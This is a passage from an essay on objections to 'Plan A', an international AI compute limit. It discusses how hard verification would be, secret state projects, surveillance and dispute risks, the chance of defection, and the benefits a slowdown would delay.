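Sceptics doubt that countries could verify a limit well enough to trust it. One of Plan A's authors estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. If the total grew tenfold, the same share would be ten times as many chips, so inspectors would have to account for a larger share of all chips to keep the hidden number from growing. Inspections could also reveal military or commercial secrets. Gan's game leaves out this risk, and the November 2025 proposal lists it among its own drawbacks.

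Monitoring could threaten citizens as well as rival states. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A would give governments physical access to nearly everything people and businesses do with AI. Only a small part of the world's compute would have a firm guarantee that nobody kept users' data, and governments could later remove that guarantee. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan could still work with much more private use, and that surveillance would be worse under most alternatives because fewer companies and governments would control advanced AI.

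According to the same critique, the plan has no procedure for settling disputes. At one point in the scenario, the American and Chinese presidents bargain, yell and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new technique. Either country could also threaten the other's data centres over something unrelated to AI safety. Radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous, so it would be harder to tell when destroying compute was justified.

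China might not want such a deal if it expects to catch up. The author replied that the country that is behind usually has more reason to agree, so if China closed the gap, the United States would become more interested. That seems plausible, but if each country expected to be ahead in a few years, both could refuse.

Defection is a serious risk even by the estimates of Plan A's supporters. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%, and the chance that a secret project overtakes the deal's members, or comes close enough to force them to respond, at around 20%. Its author still favours the plan, and estimates the chance of a great future at 95% if governments carry out a ten-year slowdown well, 50% if they rely on crude compute caps, and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's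 judgments, but they imply that a poorly designed limit would lose more than half of the benefit of a slowdown done well.

Finally, a limit delays the benefits of AI as well as its dangers. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a moratorium by one country would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Plan A's authors, responded to the worry about lost benefits in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, arguing that the world economy might double every year even under the slowdown.

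If growth were anywhere near that fast, Plan A would postpone only part of what AI could offer. The loss would be greater under the November 2025 proposal, because people might wait decades for better systems, although they could keep using existing ones. Much of that loss would fall on patients who needed a treatment that only more capable AI could discover.
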